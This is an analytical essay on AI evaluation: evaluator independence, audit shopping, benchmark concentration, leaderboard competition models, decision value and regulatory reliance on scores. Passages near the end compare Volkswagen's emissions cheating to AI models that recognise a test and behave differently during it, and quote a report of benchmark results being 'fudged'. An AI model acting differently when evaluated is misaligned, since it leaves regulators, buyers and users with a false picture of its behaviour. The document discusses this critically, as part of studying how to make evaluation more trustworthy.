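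A developer benefits from a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, so a weak test works in its favour. If a model can complete a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, it has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts in a test, and the developer would need to run 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The designer should therefore require evidence that the model is safe, and not treat a lack of evidence of danger as a pass.

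The EU's AI Act deals with a developer's temptation not to look for problems. According to Dave and colleagues, it requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. When Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed a *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, no standards existed to ensure the quality of these evaluations. The law also gives the European Commission access to models, so that it doesn't have to rely on the provider's account. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed a draft specifying that the Commission's access can extend to a model's parameters and match that of the provider's own employees.

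Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also promised minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Auditors could reduce the problem of companies judging their own work, but the promises are voluntary and include no deadline for finishing the audits.

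If each company chooses its own auditor, it can also commission several audits and publish only the best result. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing any one audit, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent audits. A public register that lists every audit before it starts would expose this practice.

### Keeping the evaluator independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, has tried to define independence. Its standard AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025, covers access to models, pay that depends on the findings, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) applies similar principles to evaluators who work inside AI companies. Those companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business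 with it, and the evaluator should keep full editorial control.

These rules address direct financial pressure. But Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman's earlier post describes funding and staff ties between the forum's members and the AI industry. These ties show that evaluators have conflicts of interest, but not that any particular finding was biased.

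Access to future contracts is harder to regulate than pay for the current one. Suppose an auditor earns £100,000 per audit whatever it finds, and expects a 90% chance of another contract after a favourable report but 50% after a critical one. A critical report then reduces its expected income by £40,000, even though no contract links its pay to its findings.

One remedy is to fix the length of the relationship in advance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators, which removes the hope of being rehired and limits their familiarity with the company. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) recommends written, multi-year access terms, so that a company can't cut off an evaluator after one unfavorable report. It argues more broadly that an evaluator's independence depends on who controls the computing power, data, funding and models the evaluator needs.

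Another remedy is to have AI companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pay into a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. A common fund stops an evaluator's pay from depending on the company it evaluates, but only if the companies don't jointly control the fund. Otherwise evaluators would still have reason to avoid findings that embarrass the whole industry.

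A seller can also prevent evaluation through its contracts. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly accepted a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product. The company removed the clause after last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies must monitor the AI they use and make sure their contracts don't prevent this. Other buyers have to negotiate the right. The school authority should insist on permission to test the tutor throughout the contract, to publish the results and to let outside researchers repeat the tests. It should do this before signing, while the developer still wants the sale.

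## Judging the effect on what researchers study

Evaluations can also change which questions researchers work on and which methods they try. Measuring this effect requires estimating what they would have studied otherwise. Suppose someone publishes a benchmark for AI tutors, and papers on tutoring rise from 100 a year to 180. If papers on automatic essay marking, a similar subject without a benchmark, rise from 100 to 150 over the same period, the benchmark explains about 30 of the 80 extra papers. Even that estimate may be too high, because people tend to build benchmarks for subjects that are already becoming popular. A funder could avoid this bias by picking ten equally active subjects and paying for benchmarks in five of them, chosen at random.

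The complaint that benchmarks narrow research combines three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What else could produce the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Attention gathers on a few datasets | Counts of how often papers use each dataset, year by year | Many new datasets that hardly anyone adopts |
| Methods become alike | Counts of papers by method, in fields with and without benchmarks | One method works better, or new hardware suits it |
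| Models become alike | Scores on many capabilities, after allowing for overall strength | Developers copy one another's published techniques |

### The record of dataset use

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied the use of datasets between 2015 and 2020. Their data came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked machine-learning papers to the datasets they used. For each of 133 tasks, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

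G = average difference in use between two datasets ÷ (2 × average use).

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 when papers use every dataset equally and 1 when they all use the same one. If a task has four datasets and papers use them 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, the average difference between two datasets is 30 and the average use is 25. G is the average difference divided by twice the average use, so here it is 30/50 = 0.6, which was also the median for 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, the researchers estimated that G had risen by 0.113 in five years. The rise was smaller for language tasks, where its size and direction depended on the statistical model.

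The Gini coefficient can rise without researchers abandoning any datasets. Suppose a task has three datasets that papers use 30 times each, and researchers then publish six new ones that papers use once each. The coefficient goes from 0 to 0.68, although the old datasets are as popular as before. Something like this probably explains part of the observed rise, since Koch and colleagues found that researchers were creating plenty of new datasets but using them less than the established ones.

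Researchers also borrowed datasets from other tasks. In more than half of the computer vision tasks, borrowed datasets made up at least 71.9% of use. Only 7.49% of image generation papers tested their methods on a dataset designed for that purpose. In language research, borrowed datasets made up less than 27.4% of use in more than half of the tasks.

In another part of the study, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of the 43,140 dataset uses. Of the eight main datasets for face recognition, four had been funded entirely by companies, the US military or the Chinese government, and those four datasets accounted for a third of use. One of them, MS-Celeb-1M, was withdrawn after a dispute over privacy. Koch and colleagues suspect that such institutions shape the field's priorities through their datasets, but they didn't test this.

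Some concentration is useful, because researchers can't compare methods or discover a dataset's faults unless many of them work on the same one, and few institutions can collect driving logs or medical records on a large scale. The figures also stop in 2020 and cover research papers, not the company announcements in which Baack and colleagues found few shared benchmarks.

### How the choice of test picks a winner

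Concentration does more harm if the choice of dataset decides which method looks best. According to *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) found that this often happens.

Which tutor ranks higher can depend on which tests become standard. The school authority marked two tutors on solving, explaining, spotting misconceptions and plain writing. Tutor A scored 82, 74, 60 and 72, and tutor B scored 70, 72, 68 and 84. If only two of these four tests had become standard, A would have had the higher average on two of the six possible pairs, B on three, and they would have tied on the other.

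Suppose A and B came from rival research methods. The pair of tests that happened to become standard would determine which method attracted students and funding. After several years of extra work, the favoured method might really be better, and it would be hard to tell that its early lead had depended on the choice of tests.

### Benchmarks and the rise of deep learning

The claim that methods have become alike rests mostly on the history of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. For *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, industry and government. They also searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for terms associated with five approaches to AI.

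By one account, benchmarks at first helped an unfashionable method. DARPA's first speech-recognition contest, in 1987, compared a system of hand-written rules with the kind of statistical model that some linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part.

For about 25 years after that, researchers used benchmarks but still worked on a variety of methods. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were all reasonably competitive, and each was fashionable at times. Accuracy mattered most, but reviewers also valued other qualities. Papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, so a method that learned from few examples could look good without having the highest final score.

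In 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, the number of deep learning papers rose sharply. Work on other approaches stayed roughly level, so those approaches made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) also treats 2013 as the first year of the shift. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, meaning that the field depends on one approach, building ever-larger networks. They argue that benchmarks encouraged this because, when a result has to beat the best score to be publishable, the safest plan is to slightly improve the current best method.

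Benchmarks alone can't explain the timing of deep learning's rise, since they had been standard for decades. Koch and Peterson themselves describe several other changes. Researchers had learned to train networks on graphics chips, and ImageNet supplied 1.3 million labelled pictures. AlexNet's design closely resembled that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Large technology companies then invested heavily. In 2022, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent over $6 billion.

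The effect of a benchmark is difficult to separate from the effect of the money that comes with it. DARPA used its contests to decide who received grants, and Freiesleben and Zezulka credit both the agency's authority and its resources with making shared benchmarks the norm. Benchmarks and research choices may also influence each other. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* argues that benchmarks favoured deep learning by rewarding accuracy, and that deep learning made the field more dependent on benchmarks because reviewers found large networks hard to understand.

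Newer studies track similar trends in other fields. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015, work using deep learning and AI has grown faster than overall scientific output in all four broad domains it covers, while traditional regression has stagnated or lagged behind. One of those domains is health and social science, where leaderboards are much less central, so a method evidently doesn't need a leaderboard in every field that adopts it. *LAND* (2026) tracks dataset citations in neuromorphic computing, which bases its designs on the nervous system, and counts about 14 datasets cited for each new one released. Both studies describe what researchers used, but neither isolates the effect of introducing a benchmark.

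### When competing developers build similar models

Developers can all use deep learning and still build models with different strengths. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, by Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), analyzes when this happens, using a mathematical model in which each developer divides its investment among several capabilities. Each developer tries to maximize its weighted average win rate against rivals across those capabilities, minus the cost of its investment. A production function describes how much capability each investment produces.

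The paper's example has two developers, North and South, and two capabilities that count equally, say problem-solving and explaining. Investing x in a capability gives North ln(1 + x) in problem-solving but ¼ ln(1 + x) in explaining. For South, the two formulas are reversed. A developer that leads by d on a capability wins on that capability with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Each unit of investment costs 1/18, on a scale where a 100% win rate is worth 1.

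Suppose North invests one unit in problem-solving and South invests one unit in explaining. Each then wins two thirds of the comparisons on its stronger capability and one third on the other. The value of a little more investment is the capability's weight, times the slope of the win-probability curve, times the capability gained. The slope is ⅔ × ⅓ = 2/9 in both cases, so North's returns per unit are

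problem-solving: ½ × 2/9 × ½ = 1/18

explaining: ½ × 2/9 × ¼ = 1/36.

More problem-solving would only just be worth the resources it uses, and explaining would be worth half the resources it uses. Because returns diminish, neither North nor South can gain by changing its plan. Both therefore specialise, even though they compete on the same leaderboard.

The result depends on how much worse each developer is at its weaker capability. The table gives the equilibrium for values other than ¼. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two developers' capability profiles. It is 0 when the developers have no strengths in common and 1 when their strengths are in the same proportions.

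| Return on the weaker capability, relative to the stronger | Investment in the stronger | Investment in the weaker | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ¾ | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Equal | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

Raman and colleagues prove more generally that developers with similar production functions can end up with similar models, while sufficiently large and lasting differences in what they do well keep their models different. Working in different ways doesn't alone guarantee different models. In another example, the two developers invest in completely different inputs, as if one hired mathematicians and the other bought data. Both inputs mainly improve the capability that carries 65% of the weight, and the resulting models have almost identical capability profiles.

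### What the arena data show

Raman and colleagues then examined Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used eight categories of request, including coding, maths and creative writing. To find each developer's relative strengths and weaknesses, they took its top model's rating in each category and subtracted the developer's overall strength and the category's average level.

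Some of these differences persisted. For 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the difference had the same sign in every quarter. Cohere's models, for example, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall strength would predict.

The researchers also found that developers' relative strengths were no more alike than randomly shuffled ones would be. This is weak evidence against a monoculture, because subtracting the category averages also removes any profile that all developers share. If every developer had built the same model, only noise would remain, and it would look random too. The size of the remaining differences is a better guide. These differences grew at first and later shrank, so developers became less specialised towards the end of the period, but not interchangeable.

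Developers also tended to improve more in categories where they were further behind. Across 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its top model, trailing the best rival by 10 more points in a category predicted 4.8 points more improvement in that category.

Chance could produce some of this pattern. If a model's coding rating is too low by chance, both its gap and its successor's improvement look too large. Correcting for noise in the ratings barely changed the estimate, and a separate check on 116,257 votes suggested that such errors would add only about 1 point per 10-point gap. The estimate may also be biased because the analysis compares each developer's gap with its own average over roughly nine releases. In series that short, even random movements appear to return towards their average, so the true tendency to catch up is probably weaker than 4.8 points.

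The leading models have also moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and over the 50th by 66%. A longer list narrows such margins even if no developer catches up. If models' ratings followed a bell curve, going from 100 models to 400 would reduce the gap between first and tenth place by nearly a fifth, well short of 53%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold.

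None of this shows that leaderboards caused the changes, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. Competition and model development change together, and every developer in the data faced public leaderboards throughout, so there is no comparison group. Even without leaderboards, developers would have caught up with one another by reading the same papers, hiring one another's staff and serving customers who all wanted better coding. A stronger test would use the dates when an arena added new categories. If developers began to improve faster at a skill soon after it got its own ranking, but not at similar skills without one, the ranking would be a more likely cause.

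The categories may also be too broad to reveal some kinds of similarity. Two models can have different average scores for maths and writing but still make many of the same mistakes in each subject. Mania and colleagues found that pairs of ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on the same image far more often than they would have been if their errors had been independent. A user who asks a second model to check the first needs one that makes different mistakes, and category ratings don't measure whether it does.

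### Rewarding wins or quality

A designer may be able to encourage variety by changing how much each win counts. In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) study users who can pick a different model for each task. The users usually pick the better model but sometimes make mistakes, especially when two models are close in quality. An ordinary win rate measures how often users pick a developer's model. Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies the quality of the model's answer by the chance that users pick the model.

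In the example, an existing model has a quality of 5 on each of two tasks. A new developer has a fixed total quality of either 8 or 12 to divide between the tasks.

| New model's quality on the two tasks | Ordinary win rate | Weighted win rate | Average quality that users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 27% | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| 8 and 0 | 48% | 3.8 | 6.4 |
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 8.5 |

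With a total of 8, the developer does better by specialising under either rule. With 12, an ordinary win rate favours the all-rounder, although users would be much better off having the specialist alongside the existing model. Once a model wins nearly every comparison on a task, improving it further can't win many more, so the developer works on the other task. The weighted rule rewards better answers even then. Donahue and Raghavan prove that the weighted rule would serve users better whenever a new model is strong enough that ordinary win rates lead its developer to equalise its chances of winning across all tasks.

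Something similar happens when two developers, North and South, make small improvements to existing models. Under ordinary win rates, both always choose the same task, because a small improvement there would win each of them the most comparisons. Under the weighted rule, they choose different tasks if their strengths already differ enough.

The weighted rule doesn't always help users. Suppose one model has a quality of 5 and a weaker one improves from 1 to 4. The average quality users get falls from 4.93 to 4.73, because they now pick the weaker model more often by mistake, yet both win rates still reward the improvement. The weighted rule also requires users to rate answers, for instance with stars, and people are often less reliable at scoring answers than at choosing between two.

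Whether specialisation is good for users depends on how many models they can use. A school authority that can license only one tutor needs one that can explain problems as well as solve them. Specialisation is likely to be milder in practice, because models can't improve on a task indefinitely. In a simulation based on a 13-task benchmark with a maximum score of 10 per task, the weighted rule led a strong newcomer to aim for full marks on 12 tasks and neglect only one.

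The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about developers. Donahue and Raghavan let a new developer choose freely where its model is strong, so the scoring rule largely determines the outcome. In Raman and colleagues' model, each developer is better at some things than others, which can keep their models different even under ordinary win rates. Both theories imply that a leaderboard based on ordinary win rates is most likely to produce similar models when strong developers have similar staff, data and methods.

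### Weighing variety against a shared goal

Supporters and critics of benchmarks largely agree that benchmarks helped deep learning become the dominant approach. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and thinks that acceptance might have taken many more years without striking results on a test that everybody understood. Hardt likewise sees benchmarks as the engine of progress in machine learning. A shared test lets outsiders prove a point without first winning over the experts, as proponents of statistical speech recognition did in 1987. Small research groups can also use shared datasets instead of collecting their own.

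Koch and Peterson accept that this made progress unusually fast, but they object to what the field gave up, such as methods that people can understand and that need less data and electricity. One scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. A researcher who needs a publication this year will usually choose a certain gain of half a point over a new idea with a small chance of transforming the field, even though the new idea may be worth more to everyone.

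The history supports a limited version of the claim that benchmarks narrow research. Benchmarks speed up work on whichever method scores best. This greatly reduces the variety of methods researchers study when one method keeps improving with more money and the score counts only accuracy. Before 2012, no method had that advantage, and benchmarks did little visible harm to variety.

Designers can't do much about the price of computing, but they can reward more than one kind of success. Suppose one method is 90% accurate after a million training examples and 60% accurate after a thousand, while another is 85% accurate after a million and 80% after a thousand. A table that reports only the results for a million examples ranks the first method higher, although a hospital with a thousand patient records should choose the second. Ranking methods separately at each amount would give researchers a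 reason to keep working on both. The designer would have to supply the training data, as the organisers of the old common tasks did.

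## Judging the effect on users, investors and governments

Suppose a firm whose work is 30% coding and 70% writing wants to buy an AI model. A popular benchmark gives coding 80% of the weight and writing 20%.

| | Coding | Writing | Benchmark total | Total weighted by the firm's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 84 | 69 |
| Model B | 75 | 80 | 76 | 78.5 |

If the firm buys the benchmark's winner, it gets A, although B would serve it better by 9.5 points. This can happen even if every score in the table is accurate, because the total uses the wrong weights for this buyer.

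The decision value of an evaluation is the improvement in the decisions it informs:

decision value = expected benefit of choosing with the result − expected benefit of choosing without it.

Choosing between A and B by coin toss would give the firm an expected 73.75 points. Following the benchmark total, which favors A, gives it 69, so the total has a decision value of −4.75 points. If the firm applies its own weights to the two separate scores, it picks B and gains 4.75 points over the coin toss. For a firm that only writes code, the same total is worth +7.5 points. A is the better choice for anyone whose work is more than about 57% coding, so following the total helps those users and harms users who do less coding.

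A result has decision value only if it changes someone's choice, however accurate it is. Even a crude test can therefore be very valuable if it prevents one serious mistake.

### How better predictions can leave users worse off

A buyer's options also depend on how developers respond to one another. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) show in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* that companies competing for users may serve those users worse after every company gets better at prediction.

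In their example, three AI tutors compete for pupils. Suppose 60% of pupils learn best from pictures and 40% from written steps, and the tutors know nothing else about a pupil. If all three use pictures, each gets a third of the pupils. A tutor that switches to written steps gets 40%, so one of them switches. Every pupil can then find a suitable tutor.

Now suppose a short quiz lets all three companies divide pupils into two equal groups. In one group, 60% need written steps and 40% need pictures, so the three tutors still offer both between them. In the other, 80% need pictures and 20% need written steps. A tutor that offered written steps to this group would get only 20% of its pupils instead of a third, so all three offer pictures. The 20% who need written steps, a tenth of all pupils, no longer have a suitable tutor.

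| | Without the quiz | With the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the most accurate possible single tutor | 40% | 30% |
| Pupils for whom no tutor is suitable | 0% | 10% |
| Chance that a tutor picked at random is suitable | 53% | 67% |

If a group has two kinds of user and m equally well-known companies to choose from, some company will serve the minority only if the minority makes up more than 1/m of the group. Smaller minorities can therefore be served when there are more companies. With six tutors, the threshold is about 17%, so one of them would gain by offering written steps to the 20%.

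A single tutor would have failed 30% of pupils even with the quiz, so the result isn't an argument for monopoly. The result depends on all the companies sharing the same information about users, competing only through their predictions and caring only about market share. It also assumes that users can find the company that suits them, perhaps by trying several. If pupils instead have to use whichever tutor their school bought, they are better off with the quiz, as the last row of the table shows.

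Jagadeesan and colleagues relaxed the assumption that users always choose the right company. In their simulations, each of 50,000 small photographs stood for a user. Better image features still left users worse off in some cases. The simulations involved classifying images, so they don't show how often this happens with chatbots.

Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, study a similar market and reach a more cheerful conclusion. With two companies, a company's market share is

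½ × (share of users it serves correctly + share that only it serves correctly).

Suppose South's tutor suits 80% of pupils. North can build a tutor that suits 80%, including 10% whom South's tutor doesn't suit, or one that suits 76%, including 18% whom South's doesn't. The less accurate tutor would win North 47% of pupils instead of 45%, and 98% of pupils would have a suitable tutor instead of 90%. In Einav and Rosenfeld's experiments, competition among only a few companies quickly brought users close to the best possible outcome.

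The two papers are compatible because Einav and Rosenfeld study the effect of companies joining a market, while Jagadeesan and colleagues study the effect of all the companies getting better information. Both give evaluators a reason to also publish the share of tasks that at least one available model gets right. A leaderboard of individual accuracy would have ranked North's more useful tutor lower.

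### A simulated market

Dave and colleagues built a simulation with six developers, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of users. In each of 40 monthly rounds, developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, and the evaluator publishes scores. Users then decide whether to switch models, the regulator may intervene, and funders set each developer's funding for the next round. Language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders, while the users and the news outlet follow fixed rules.

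Each simulated AI model has six abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and communication. A benchmark gives each ability a weight, and each group of users has its own needs. The researchers compared a benchmark's published score with the satisfaction of the users whose needs most closely matched what it tested. When they replaced all 13 public benchmarks with private ones, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on ten and widened on the three that tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

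The clinical test shows how the gap can widen. It mainly measures knowledge, but its private version gives more credit for reasoning, where the simulated models are stronger. Suppose a model scores 60 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning. Its overall score is 67 if knowledge counts for 65% and reasoning for 35%, and 70 if they count equally. The score rises by 3 points, but the model that patients and doctors use is the same.

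This finding concerns private tests that reward a different mix of abilities from the public ones. When the researchers kept the weight on each ability the same and changed only how the evaluator reported results, the stable pattern disappeared. In a version where developers followed fixed rules, rescoring the same models with new weights accounted for 93% to 96% of the change. The simulation therefore provides little evidence on whether secrecy makes developers build better models. It does suggest checking that a private test covers the same abilities in the same proportions as the public test it replaces.

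Dave and colleagues have good reasons to present their results as hypotheses. They chose the benchmarks' weights, the users' needs and the formula for satisfaction, and these choices partly determine the gap. A language model that plays an investment committee produces decisions that sound plausible, but it has no money at stake and may have learned from its training text how such committees are supposed to behave. Ten runs with the same model are also more alike than ten real markets would be. Repeating the experiment with another company's model helps less than it seems to, because both models learned from much of the same text.

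The rule-based version and the language models produced the same direction of change for 12 of 13 benchmarks, so the main result doesn't depend on how language models reason. But both versions use the same scoring formula, and in a small comparison about evaluators' conflicts of interest, they produced opposite changes in market concentration. To confirm the main finding, researchers would have to survey real users before and after some benchmarks went private, and compare them with users of similar benchmarks that stayed public.

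### When scores move money

A measurement is performative when people's responses to it change the thing it measures. Dave and colleagues apply the term to funders, who give more money to developers with high scores and so make high scores more valuable.

Suppose two companies, North and South, have equally good models with a true accuracy of 76%, but luck gives North a score of 78% and South 74%. Investors respond to the scores by giving North £60 million and South £40 million, and every £10 million buys a point of real improvement. A year later the true figures are 82% and 80%. North now has the better model, so anyone who checks whether the original test predicted later quality will conclude that it did. Performativity can also make a score less accurate, as when developers respond to it by training their models specifically for the test.

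A funder that supports the ten highest-scoring applicants each year could measure its own influence by comparing how the tenth and eleventh do afterwards. Their scores will usually be almost the same, so a gap that later opens between them, averaged over many years of awards, is mostly the effect of the money.

Benchmark scores probably matter less for a developer's first large investment. *Kingmaking* (Zava, 2026) points out that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars before a product exists, and estimates that doubling this cost removes about two thirds of the possible backers. If 90 investors could afford one training run, about 30 could afford one that cost twice as much, and 10 one that cost four times as much. This small group chooses which companies will compete before there is a finished model for customers to judge or evaluators to test. Benchmarks can have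 more influence on later investments. Economists are now studying this link directly, for example in *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

Developers behave as if scores also affect sales. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This is evidence that a developer valued high scores, but it doesn't show how many customers they brought in. A correlation between scores and sales wouldn't show that either, because better models tend to score higher and would sell better anyway.

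Leaderboard corrections offer a cleaner test of whether scores affect purchases. When the operator fixes a mistake, a model's score changes without any change to the model. If its sales then change more than those of similar models, the score was probably affecting purchases. A researcher could use an event like Arena's recalculation of one model's scores in July 2026.

### When governments rely on scores

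Governments often need different information than buyers do. A buyer can often choose well from a correct ranking, but a government deciding whether a system is safe enough to sell needs accurate scores.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Branford and Kraft cite this as a case where benchmark results can determine whether a product reaches the market. They also describe how a convenient measure can become a standard without any government choosing it. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for hateful and toxic language, uses an automated service, Perspective API, to score models' answers. Despite known biases, the benchmark was included in larger collections of tests used to judge responsible AI. Perspective API is now due to close, so anyone who relied on its scores will need another way to compare new models with old ones.

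When approval depends on a predictable test, a company can design its product to behave differently during the test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, describes how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. In 2015 American regulators learned that the cars' test results did not reflect their emissions on the road. AI developers could also make a model behave differently when it is being tested, or the model could learn to do so without anyone intending it.

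Monitoring AI systems after release would help expose such differences. The AI Act already requires this monitoring for high-risk systems, along with reports of serious incidents. But Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by NIST, the American standards agency, which found that methods for monitoring AI after release are much less developed than those for testing it beforehand. Governments therefore have little evidence about whether the tests they rely on predict what happens in use.

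### Whose needs the tests cover

Branford and Kraft argue that benchmarks also distribute benefits and harms unfairly. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, in which several had too many questions about men and about Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular datasets. A high score on such a test may look like evidence of general knowledge when it mainly reflects knowledge of the West.

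Representative weights don't fully solve this problem. Suppose 90 users ask only about Western countries, 10 ask only about other countries, and a benchmark weights the two subjects 90 to 10.

| | Western questions | Other questions | Benchmark total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 86 |
| Model B | 84 | 80 | 83.6 |

If everyone buys A, the 90 users each do 3 points better than if they had tossed a coin, and the other 10 each do 15 points worse. The benchmark's average decision value is still positive, at 1.2 points per user. If the designer publishes the two scores separately and those 10 users buy B, the average rises to 4.2 points and neither group loses.

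Branford and Kraft also describe workers who write and label test questions for low and unstable pay, and argue that prestige and trust increasingly go to the industry-funded laboratories that can afford to compete. They connect these harms with four forms of oppression that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young described: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. In their view, the harms can arise even if each designer and developer behaves defensibly, because the harms come from how the whole field works.

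Defenders of benchmarks can reply that developers would have reasons to neglect poorer users even without leaderboards, since those users bring in less money. A new benchmark can expose the neglect and give developers an incentive to correct it, which is one reason to build tests such as HELM Arabic. Public tests have also helped outsiders, as in the 1987 speech-recognition contest, but this argument is now weaker for general-purpose models because few outsiders can pay for the training needed to win.

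There is stronger evidence that the questions are skewed than that the skew has consequences. To measure the consequences, researchers would have to compare models' error rates for different groups and check whether developers improved fastest on the subjects that benchmarks covered. Branford and Kraft make a stronger claim, that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude people from debates about AI. The computer-checked proofs of open Erdős problems are a clear counterexample, since they are real results that anyone can verify.

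### Whether better tests can solve the problem

Gasser and colleagues argue that better tests can reduce these problems but can't remove the underlying instability. A harder test only restarts the process, because developers will adapt to it too. They therefore want institutions to examine the tests as well as the AI systems.

One proposal is to publish several measures instead of one total score, use evaluators with different incentives, and give every major evaluation an expiry date unless somebody shows that it still works. Reviewers would look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly approach the maximum or rise without any improvement in real use.

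They go too far in arguing that AI is a special case because nothing stands between an evaluation and a model's adaptation to it. A model doesn't usually learn from a benchmark while taking it. A developer has to decide to train on similar tasks, and designers can influence that decision by changing the rewards or by tuning every model before the test. Models that recognise a test and change their behaviour are a more serious problem, because new questions of the same kind won't fix it.

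Instability also depends on how closely the proxy matches the target. It is small for computer-checked proofs, because a developer can raise its score only by producing what the designer wanted. Gasser and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for tests of safety, fairness and usefulness, which rely on loose proxies.

High scores alone don't show that a benchmark has decayed. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Epoch AI's benchmarking staff discuss why models reaching the top of a test is less alarming than it seems, and how AI can speed up the writing of new tests. A test that every model passes may still accurately measure a skill they have all learned, but it no longer helps anyone choose between them.

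Gasser and colleagues compare AI governance to the Hubble Space Telescope, which sent back blurred pictures in 1990 because a faulty instrument had measured its misshapen mirror as correct. The comparison supports their call for independent checks more than their claim about instability, because the mirror didn't adapt to the instrument, and a second, accurate measurement would have found the fault.

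Decision value gives the school authority a practical way to apply an expiry date. Suppose the better of two tutors is worth £100,000 more to its pupils, and the higher-scoring tutor is the better one with probability p. Compared with tossing a coin, the test is worth

(p − ½) × £100,000.

When the test is new, trials in classrooms might show that p is 90%, which makes the test worth £40,000 per decision. If developers' preparation later reduces p to 60%, the test is worth only £10,000 per decision. If running it costs £15,000, the authority should replace it, even if scores are still rising.
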